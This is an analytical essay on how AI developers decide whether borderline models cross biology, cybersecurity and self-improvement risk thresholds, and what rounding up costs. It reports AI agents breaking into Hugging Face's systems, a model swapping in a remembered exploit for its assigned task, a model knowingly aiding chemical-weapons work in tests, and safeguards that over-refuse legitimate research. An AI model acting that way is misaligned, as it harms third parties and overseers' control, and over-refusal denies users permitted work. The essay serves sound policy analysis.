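Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz objects that the revised threshold covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts, not other ways it could help attackers. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in the report without changing its conclusions. The first objection matters most for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could give attackers significant help.

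OpenAI also did not classify Astra as Critical, its highest level for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it can help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human help. Astra did not reach the cutoff on any of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for this threshold.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of modified viral shells | 0.600 | 0.528 |
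| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI calls these marks preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Where a developer sets the mark can decide whether a model passes. OpenAI's first test uses the same kind of viral shell as Anthropic's, but Anthropic set its mark at the performance of a basic protein model. That protein model scored 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra would easily have passed a mark set in Anthropic's way. The two developers' scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic gave its model none. But someone told only that Mythos 5.1 passed and Astra failed could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model was more capable.

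### Automating AI research

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, though the company was finding a crossing harder to rule out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

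Sixteen matching answers are weaker evidence here than sixteen independent judgements would be, because the respondents worked at the same company, with the same model, and probably discussed it with each other. Their productivity estimates also varied widely, which suggests that they had very different experiences of the model or different ideas of what they were estimating.

Anthropic's older policy was still in force, so the company had to show that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. A strict reader could argue that the survey didn't show this.

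If Anthropic had treated the model as over the threshold, it would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing unintended goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It had already promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write sabotage risk reports for clearly more capable models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) says that the report on Opus 4.6 described the risk as low but not negligible. In some tests where Opus 4.6 operated a computer, it knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons.

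Anthropic also asked outsiders to check its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February Risk Report, then wrote a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends reading the first review, which assesses the report as METR originally received it.

By September 2026 the revised threshold was in force. Anthropic no longer ran the old automated tests, because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. Instead it relied on employees' experience with Mythos 5.1, which did not seem close to replacing them, and on measures of its own progress, which did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic has removed many of those measures from the public version of the August Risk Report, so readers can't check them. It said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete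 tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of acceleration. Two months later, Zinner reports, it made a determination based on expected acceleration.

OpenAI's judgement changed almost as quickly. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement. Astra had solved 78% of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. OpenAI considered this a meaningful improvement but still below its threshold for High. On November 17 it released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the new Astra reached High and Sol did not.

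### Cybersecurity

In 2025, Google warned for the first time that a model was approaching one of its critical levels, after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. It later reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with biological and other weapons. Google did not determine that either model had reached the critical level.

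In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialised in programming. A model at this level removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. It began sending some suspicious requests to a less capable model and offered fuller access to vetted security professionals.

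A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In July 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below this level. The model could find flaws and parts of an attack, but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

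Astra was much closer. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component. The score was partly misleading because some flaws were old enough for Astra to have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second version of the test with 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model, and found and used two unreported flaws.

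OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on real software, supervising it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

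Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, was less successful in getting Astra to break strong defences. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. However, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had shown success against one browser and one operating system, but the first definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, so someone reading the threshold strictly could have argued that Astra fell short. OpenAI still announced on September 1 that it believed Astra had reached Critical. It had presented its earlier decisions in biology and cybersecurity as precautions taken without definitive evidence, but it did not describe this one that way.

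Later tests supported the decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports results from the hardest simulated network run by AISI, the UK government's AI institute. The network tests whether a model can mount new kinds of attack on a well-defended company. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before a technical problem stopped the twelfth, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, so the earlier decision to keep it below Critical also looks right. However, a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one that people are monitoring.

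Because of the determination, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built stronger protections. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored every internal use in which the model could operate tools, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. Separately, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back some large training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28.

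OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) notes that the Critical level had been theoretical until then. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### How OpenAI separates High from Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. In cybersecurity, where both GPT-6.2 models are already Critical, the only tests tied to a level are for Critical. In self-improvement, the only tests tied to a level are for High.

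OpenAI defines High capability in biology in terms of novices and known threats, so its tests for that level cover laboratory problems that a novice would struggle with. It defines Critical partly in terms of experts and new threats, so the tests for that level cover biological design. Answering every laboratory question correctly would not bring a model any closer to passing the design tests. The scores therefore can't show how far a model has progressed from High to Critical, a problem common to all ordinal scales.

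OpenAI also runs tests that do not determine a model's capability level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another tests whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology, and grades their originality separately from their accuracy. These tests come closer to measuring the creative skills that Anthropic's experts found lacking in Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI still describes them as exploratory.

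Outside testers found no reason to move GPT-6.2 Astra up a level in biology. SecureBio saw mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct jump in ability. It did find that an early variant rarely refused to help with evading DNA-synthesis screening when the separate classifiers were turned off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so this fault would have mattered mainly if the classifiers had failed.

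### Do developers round up only when it is cheap?

These cases suggest that developers may assign a borderline model to the next level only when that level's safeguards are ready and affordable. They may instead be following the evidence, which has usually been weaker at the higher thresholds.

| Decision | Were the safeguards ready? | Evidence of a crossing | Rounded up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, known weapons | Yes | Suggestive | Yes |
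| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Yes | Not definitive | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Yes | Not definitive | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, entry-level AI research | Mostly | Most tests saturated, but staff unconvinced | No |
| Mythos 5.1, novel weapons | Partly | Automated tests passed, but experts unconvinced | No |
| GPT-5.6, Critical in cybersecurity | No | Weak | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in biology | No | Weak | No |
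| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Not at first | Strong | Yes |

Five of the eight cases are consistent with both explanations. In the first three, the safeguards were ready and the evidence was enough to cause concern. For GPT-5.6 and for Astra's biology rating, the safeguards weren't ready and the evidence was weak. OpenAI says it is only beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology.

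Astra's cybersecurity rating is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. When OpenAI first suspected that the model might be Critical, it had not built the necessary safeguards, and building them delayed a major release. OpenAI still chose the higher rating. The evidence for that rating was hard to dismiss, since the model had just broken into a browser and an operating system.

This case is still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, that the readiness of OpenAI's safeguards affected when it made its decision official. OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical, spent several weeks strengthening its protections, and announced the determination two days before the release. But it was also running more tests during those weeks, so the delay may have had more to do with the evidence.

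Opus 4.6 is a problem for the hypothesis in the other direction. Crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to write a case about the risks, because it already had the security measures it had introduced with Opus 4. If developers rounded up whenever it took little extra work, Anthropic should have done so here. But it determined that the model was below the threshold and published a similar report anyway. Perhaps it expected a formal crossing to have other disadvantages, such as bad publicity or pressure to do more at the next threshold, but there is no direct evidence of this.

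The rival explanation, that the evidence differed between cases, fits Astra well but fits Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 less well. Both models had done well on most of the automated tests for the relevant threshold. At the lower thresholds, developers treated results like these as a reason to classify a model as having crossed the threshold. At the higher ones, Anthropic gave more weight to the opinions of staff or experts who thought the models fell short. Developers seem to have required stronger proof at the higher thresholds, so differences in the evidence can't be the whole explanation.

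A developer can reasonably ask for stronger proof when safeguards are expensive or add little protection, because the cut-off probability is then higher. But a developer that only wanted to avoid the expense would also ask for stronger proof. None of these developers published its probability of a crossing or its estimate of the costs, so outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

Developers also build safeguards partly in response to evidence that their models are approaching a threshold. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards in 2024 because it expected its models to need them soon. Safeguards started this early may be finished by the time a model is borderline. Ready safeguards and decisions to round up would then occur together even if readiness had no influence on the decisions.

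OpenAI's November decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement is weak evidence of how the company decides borderline cases. By then OpenAI had tightened its internal security because of the first Astra's hacking abilities, which may have made the High safeguards easier to adopt. The model was also more capable than its predecessor, which OpenAI had rated below High.

The eight decisions come from only two companies, and OpenAI's later decisions in biology largely repeat its first. The eight also exclude any case in which a developer rounded down without mentioning its doubts, the kind of case most likely to support the hypothesis. On this evidence, ready safeguards probably make developers more willing to round up when tests are inconclusive. But they are neither necessary nor sufficient, since OpenAI rounded up without them once it had strong evidence, and Anthropic did not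 round up Opus 4.6 despite having them ready.

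## What it costs always to round up

A developer whose safeguards are ready could stop arguing about inconclusive tests and always round up. In principle, no other way of handling doubtful models would miss fewer dangerous ones. The drawbacks depend largely on what the developer's framework requires when a model crosses the threshold. If it required only a public announcement, rounding up would not block a biologist's question, delay a release or take up an engineer's time. But outsiders would learn less from each announcement, because they could not tell the clearly dangerous models from the doubtful ones.

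### Blocked work

The most visible drawback of always rounding up is that safeguards sometimes block users' legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons, raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next generation adds about 1% to computing costs, and it blocked 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

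Even when the average is this low, the rate among specialists can be much higher. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first generation wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which covers science at PhD level. If one query in 200 were as specialised as the GPQA questions, wrongly blocking 26% of them would add only 0.13 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The researchers expected the problem to shrink, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors without becoming easier to evade.

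How much help biology researchers lose to refusals depends greatly on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 leading models on the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models accessed through Anthropic's systems as for the others, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 times after allowing for similarities between answers from the same model.

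Models that refused more prompts did not reliably provide better protection. Weidener and colleagues scored each model with Youden's J, which is the share of harmful prompts it refuses minus the share of legitimate prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. On this test, it refused more legitimate prompts than they did but was no better at detecting dual-use requests, which could serve either research or weapons.

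*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested models on whole research tasks, suggests why this can happen. Models tended to react to the wording of a request instead of the biology behind it. They might refuse a routine task that contained a suspicious keyword, but miss a hazard hidden in a file describing a protein's structure. In the cut-off formula, such a safeguard has a high burden F and a low e, the share of harm it averts.

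The best reply comes from *BioTIER* (2026), which compared 52 models and found that a model can refuse more questions in high-risk areas without refusing more questions about biology in general. Most of the models answered the large majority of harmless questions. Over-refusal is therefore a fault in particular safeguards, and developers can reduce it while still rounding up.

Anthropic took this cautious approach when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A less capable model answered the blocked queries. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, which cut these diversions by about 85%. It did this without deciding that the model was any less dangerous, so most of the burden had come from where it drew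 the line between permitted and blocked requests.

The remaining 15% matters a good deal to specialists. After the update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks work on toxins could easily block similar research.

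Security researchers had similar complaints. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that it refused to read even a blog post if it was remotely related to cybersecurity. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic had warned at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

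Some of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless in case they are not. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also blocked penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with the owner's permission, until it had better ways to identify trustworthy users. Anthropic did not intend to block debugging and secure coding, but they could still fall within the margin.

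For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic again chose "a wider safety margin" because the model was better at hacking. It expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch, but more than with Opus 5. In tests without the separate classifiers, the model refused only 0.34% of sensitive but harmless requests on Claude's website, which suggests that the classifiers do most of the blocking. Anthropic had placed the underlying model in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers, so the extra blocking did not result from rounding up to the higher tier, and a stricter standard of proof for that tier would not have removed it.

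Users who are refused by one model can sometimes get an answer from another. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes asking several models about a way to remove human DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, answered in three and a half minutes for five cents. An expert colleague scored that answer 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%.

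This comparison used only one question and one grader, but its result is relevant to both sides of the formula. A researcher who can easily switch models loses little from a refusal, so counting blocked requests overstates F. An attacker may be able to switch just as easily, in which case the safeguards also prevent less harm. How much less depends on whether the other model is as useful for weapons work, which this comparison did not test.

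*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The cases show that attackers do use the protected models, but not how much harm the blocks prevented, since nobody knows what the users would have achieved with Claude or what they did next.

### What outsiders can learn from a classification

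Suppose a developer has 20 models. Two have a 90% chance of having crossed a threshold, ten have a 15% chance and eight have a 1% chance. How much outsiders learn from the label "crossed" depends on how high the chance must be before the developer applies it.

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Models declared | Average chance that a declared model has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance above 50% | 2 | 90% |
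| Chance above 5% | 12 | 27.5% |
| Any doubt at all | 20 | 16.9% |

Under the last rule, outsiders learn nothing from the label. The average chance across all 20 models is 16.9%, which a well-informed outsider would have assumed without the label. The 5% rule may still be the right one for choosing safeguards, but it makes the label a poor guide to which models are dangerous. This loss of information comes from rounding up and would remain even if the safeguards were free. The developer can avoid most of it by publishing its estimate of the chance alongside the label.

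Something like the effect in the last row may already be happening at the lower biological threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the 2026 policy as calling for ASL-3 protections on essentially all of Anthropic's future models. If that reading is right, people will learn little about a new model from hearing that it has these protections.

The loss matters because Anthropic wanted to use its thresholds for more than setting safeguards. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could present the evidence to governments and other companies and persuade them to act too. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened. It said the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and its models had spent a long time in a "zone of ambiguity".

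Biology was its main example. The models had passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. A long laboratory trial it had supported did not settle the matter. The company rounded up, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

An inconclusive test can justify a precaution that a company takes at its own expense, but persuading a government to impose that precaution on everyone usually takes stronger evidence. A company with a 5% cut-off should apply safeguards to a model that has a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold, but a sceptical official could reply that the model is probably safe.

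### Crying wolf

Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks that strong public action while the risk is unclear could do harm. Nine months after Anthropic first applied ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and he expects such periods of uncertainty to last a long time. If a company paused development on its own during one, it would probably look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. People might see the pause as a false alarm. Karnofsky does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but would not promise one in advance.

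GovAI sees more value in a pause. Because a pause would be expensive, it would be a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and it might spur others to act. A company that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway will not provoke the same reaction. These are competing predictions about how governments and rivals would behave, and there is little evidence for either.

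The comparison with the boy who cried wolf is also imperfect, because the villagers could see that there was no wolf, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a model that was rounded up was dangerous. If a developer announces ten precautionary classifications, each with an independent 15% chance of being correct, and no disaster follows, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the models had crossed the threshold. There may have been no disaster because the safeguards worked or because nobody tried to misuse the models.

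People might still stop listening, especially if each announcement sounded as if the developer had discovered a dangerous capability. If the developer instead says "we put the chance at 15%", a year without incidents does not refute it. It also helps to have evidence, as OpenAI did when it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and could point to a working attack on a browser.

False alarms damage credibility mainly because of the duties that crossing a threshold triggers. Anthropic asked nothing of its competitors when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, so it would have lost little credibility if the decision had been overcautious. A pause or a call for emergency regulation uses up far more credibility.

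### Why a strict rule can produce fewer declarations

When a company must round up if in doubt, but also judges whether there is doubt, it has an incentive to conclude that its model is clearly below the threshold. The more burdensome a crossing would be, the stronger that incentive. GovAI lists this problem among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could have misled the public about the risk.

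In Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic, staff generally understood the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have such protection ready by then without something close to a pause. This created heavy pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions because of it.

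This comes from one person who wanted the policy changed, though it is more believable because it is awkward for an employee to admit. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both did well on most automated tests, but Anthropic kept them below higher thresholds. Those decisions are equally consistent with such pressure and with Anthropic's stated reason, that staff and experts had found real weaknesses.

Suppose a developer has nine models, with chances of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of having crossed a threshold. Its written rule is to declare a crossing whenever there is doubt. But only the developer sees all the evidence, so it can avoid the rule by claiming that a model is clearly below the threshold. If it does this with a model that has crossed, it expects to lose 20 units through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It will therefore declare a crossing only if the duties that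 follow would cost it less than 20 units times the chance that the model has crossed.

A dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm, nearly all of it to people other than the developer. Mild duties cost the developer 1 unit for each declared model and avert 800 units of harm if the model is dangerous. Strict duties cost 12 units and avert 950.

| Duties after a crossing | Developer declares if the chance is above | Models declared | Expected harm averted |
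|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 9 | 3,240 |
| Strict | 60% | 3 | 2,280 |
| Strict, with an expected penalty of 240 for a false denial | 5% | 9 | 3,848 |

If the developer were honest, the public would prefer the strict duties for all nine models. Even for the model with a 10% chance, they cost 11 units more than the mild duties but avert 15 more units of harm on average. With a self-interested developer, the strict duties avert about 30% less harm than the mild ones, because six of the models escape all duties. The last row shows an alternative to lighter duties. An outside auditor who was likely to catch a false denial could raise the expected penalty, and the strict duties would then work as intended.

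The example assumes that an undeclared model gets no extra protection, but a developer may apply extra safeguards without declaring anything. Anthropic, for example, judged that its newest model fell short of CB-2 but still released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Such safeguards reduce the harm from a missing declaration, though outsiders still get the wrong idea of what the model can do.

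Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from the same incentive. He repeats a point by a commenter called aysja that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities accurately when the result might force a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. Mowshowitz thinks the old safety levels were meant to force the company to take an expensive step or admit that it had not. Under the new policy, Anthropic must make a strong argument that its models are safe in some circumstances, but it also decides whether that argument is strong.

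An escape clause does not remove the incentive either. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI points out that a company relying on such a clause has a reason to argue that its own model adds little to the total risk, even if it adds a lot.

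Karnofsky's solution was to make honesty easier. Anthropic's risk reports do not block a release, whatever they conclude, so the people writing them have less reason to play down a danger. Mowshowitz accepts that this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete, but thinks the policy's most serious omission is that it sets no conditions a model must meet before release. Anthropic is now more likely to hear bad news, but it has given up a rule that would have required it to act on that news.

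### Staff time and slower releases

Safeguards also take up the time of people who could be reducing other risks. To deploy the ASL-3 classifiers, Anthropic's staff had to build them into its products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers' complaints, decide who deserved an exemption and make sure partners ran them too. Karnofsky believes that the company's models would never have become so hard to misuse without the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

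Karnofsky is more doubtful about security. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against theft of the model's weights, especially limits on outgoing data. This may have drawn effort away from many smaller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Karnofsky also warns that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

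A developer does most of this work only once for each level. Suppose that building a set of safeguards costs 10 units, applying them to a model costs another 0.5, and they would avert 20 units of harm from a dangerous model. If the developer counts the whole building cost against its first doubtful model, rounding up is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 52.5%. For every later model, that cut-off is 2.5%. A developer that expects to use the safeguards on ten models should spread the building cost across them, which gives a cut-off of 7.5% for each. Rounding up is therefore cheap once a level's safeguards exist, but rounding up to a new level can be very expensive, particularly if nobody knows how to build the safeguards it requires.

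Anthropic says that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that the stronger protections in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

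A company that stopped to build such protections might fall behind. Anthropic argues that less careful developers would then lead the field, and that it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. GovAI agrees that this is a real problem, but thinks it gives Anthropic a reason to campaign harder for regulation than it has. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

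The competition argument is a weaker case against rounding up than it sounds, because it applies to duties that stop a developer from working or releasing models, and few precautions do that. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Fable 5 with strong safeguards already in place, and a broad classifier let it launch Fable 5 sooner. OpenAI delayed Astra, but only by weeks. The argument is strongest where a developer would have to wait several years to build security that can withstand attacks by states.

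### The 2026 rewrite and its critics

Anthropic described several of these costs when it explained its new policy. It said that the ambiguous test results had weakened its public case, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at higher levels were very hard to meet alone. The company considered defining the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

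Anthropic instead moved the most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its own goals. One goal is to outperform the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme at finding weaknesses in its systems. Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public but says the goals are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic stands to gain from this reasoning, because lighter duties save it money and let it release models sooner. Any company could also use the same arguments to excuse itself from any promise. It is therefore important to check which arguments depend on Anthropic's word. Outside researchers have measured the burden on biologists, and the laboratory trial supports the claim that the evidence is ambiguous. The account of internal pressure comes from an employee, though it fits the incentives visible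 in the old policy. The prediction that a pause would backfire has the least support, and it also favors Anthropic the most.

Breaking a commitment also does harm. Mowshowitz says that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions, and predicts that the change will weaken commitments at other companies. GovAI reports that some people now trust the new promises less. Anthropic had let them think it was firmly bound to pause. GovAI was less troubled than some by the loss of the pause commitment, because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

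It also says that the company could have promised more at little expense, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level. Duties like these would give a developer little reason to deny that its model had crossed a threshold.

The success of ASL-3 is the critics' best evidence that rounding up can be worth its drawbacks. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better classifiers, and notes that some other companies adopted similar ones. The classifiers' false-positive rate and the computing power they needed both fell sharply once engineers had to run them every day. Anthropic kept these protections when it rewrote the policy and, according to GovAI, added a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

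## Ways to act on doubt without forcing a yes or no

When a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold, it is reporting evidence, choosing safeguards and sometimes committing to a pause, all at once. Several designs would let it do these things separately, though most would still require the hard judgement at another step.

### Publishing the finding separately from the response

A developer could report one of three findings instead of two: "ruled out", "not ruled out" or "shown". For example, it could report "ruled out" when the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is below 5%, "shown" when the chance is above 80%, and "not ruled out" in between. It would still apply the stronger safeguards to every model above the 5% cut-off.

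Of the 20 models in the previous section, 12 were labeled "crossed", with an average chance of 27.5% that they had crossed the threshold. With three findings instead of that single label, outsiders can see that two of the 12 have a 90% chance and ten have a 15% chance. The same 12 models still get the safeguards.

The middle finding covers a wide range of probabilities, however. A model with a 6% chance of having crossed the threshold and one with a 79% chance would both be "not ruled out", so the developer should also publish its estimate. Developers would also still have an incentive to avoid a burdensome label. If only "shown" triggers a pause, a developer whose estimate is 85% has a reason to look for doubts that would lower it.

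### Provisional classification

A provisional classification treats a model as above a threshold for now, with a stated way to revise the decision. Without a way to revise it, the classification tends to become permanent. Anterola and colleagues report that the provisional CB-1 classification Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 in 2025 still applied to Anthropic's new models in April 2026.

The developer should therefore name a test, a review date and the result that would reverse the decision. For example, if a model has a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold, the developer could use the harder test from earlier sections, which 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones pass. A fail would lower the chance to 2.2%, below the 5% cut-off, so the developer can promise to drop the extra safeguards if the model fails. A saturated test would be a poor choice because its result would almost never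 reverse the decision.

The promise must also specify how many times the developer may run the test. If the developer can run it five times and a single fail is enough to end the classification, 41% of dangerous models would lose it, assuming the results are independent. A model that lost it would still have a 6.7% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should have kept the safeguards. A fail on a small computing budget should not end a classification either. Anterola and colleagues note that models did up to 59% better on one simulated cyberattack with ten times as many tokens, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

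If the review date arrives before the test is finished, it seems better to keep the safeguards, so that the developer bears the burden of its own delay. If they lapsed, the developer would gain by working slowly.

Provisionally treating a model as above the threshold is much more useful than provisionally treating it as below. The developer can remove a precautionary classifier after a reassuring test, but it can't recover model weights stolen while the model was under weaker protection.

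### Matching the safeguards to the probability

A developer with several packages of safeguards can choose a stronger one as it becomes more likely that a model has crossed the threshold. In this example, a model that has crossed it would do 25 units of harm without extra safeguards.

| Package | Total cost | Harm averted if the model has crossed | Cut-off for moving up to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light: block only the most dangerous requests | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |
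| Standard: block a wider range and monitor users | 1 | 20 | 8% |
| Strict: admit only vetted users | 3 | 24 | 50% |

Each cut-off is the extra cost of a package divided by the extra harm it averts. For instance, moving from the standard package to the strict one costs 2 more units and averts 4 more units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% likely to have crossed the threshold.

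The light package helps most when ordinary safeguards and the standard package are about equally good. At a 5% chance that the model crosses the threshold, both have an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 0.95 for the light package. The light package also reduces the harm from small errors in estimating that chance. Suppose the chance is really 10% but the developer estimates 4%. If it could choose only between ordinary safeguards and the standard package, it would keep ordinary safeguards, and its expected loss would be 1 unit higher than under the best choice. With the light package available, it would choose that instead, and the difference would be 0.2 units.

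But the developer now has three borders to argue about. If its estimates can be off by 2 percentage points, a single cut-off at 5% leaves it unsure about models between 3% and 7%. With three packages, the borders at 2%, 8% and 50% leave it unsure about three times as much of the scale. Experts whose estimates range from 1% to 15% used to disagree about one decision, and now they can recommend three different packages. Google's Tracked Capability Levels have the same drawback, since each new level needs a definition and some models will barely meet or miss it.

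Some safeguards can vary smoothly and need no levels. Suppose blocking a request costs 1 unit, and answering a malicious one would do 2,000 units of harm if the model is dangerous. A classifier should block a request when

q > 1 / (2,000p),

where q is the chance that the request is malicious and p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. At p = 15%, the classifier should block anything with more than a 0.33% chance of being malicious. At p = 60%, it should block anything above 0.08%. Nobody has to say whether the model has crossed. Outsiders would find this harder to check than a fixed package, though, and a developer under commercial pressure could loosen it a little at a time.

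### Building thresholds from expected harm

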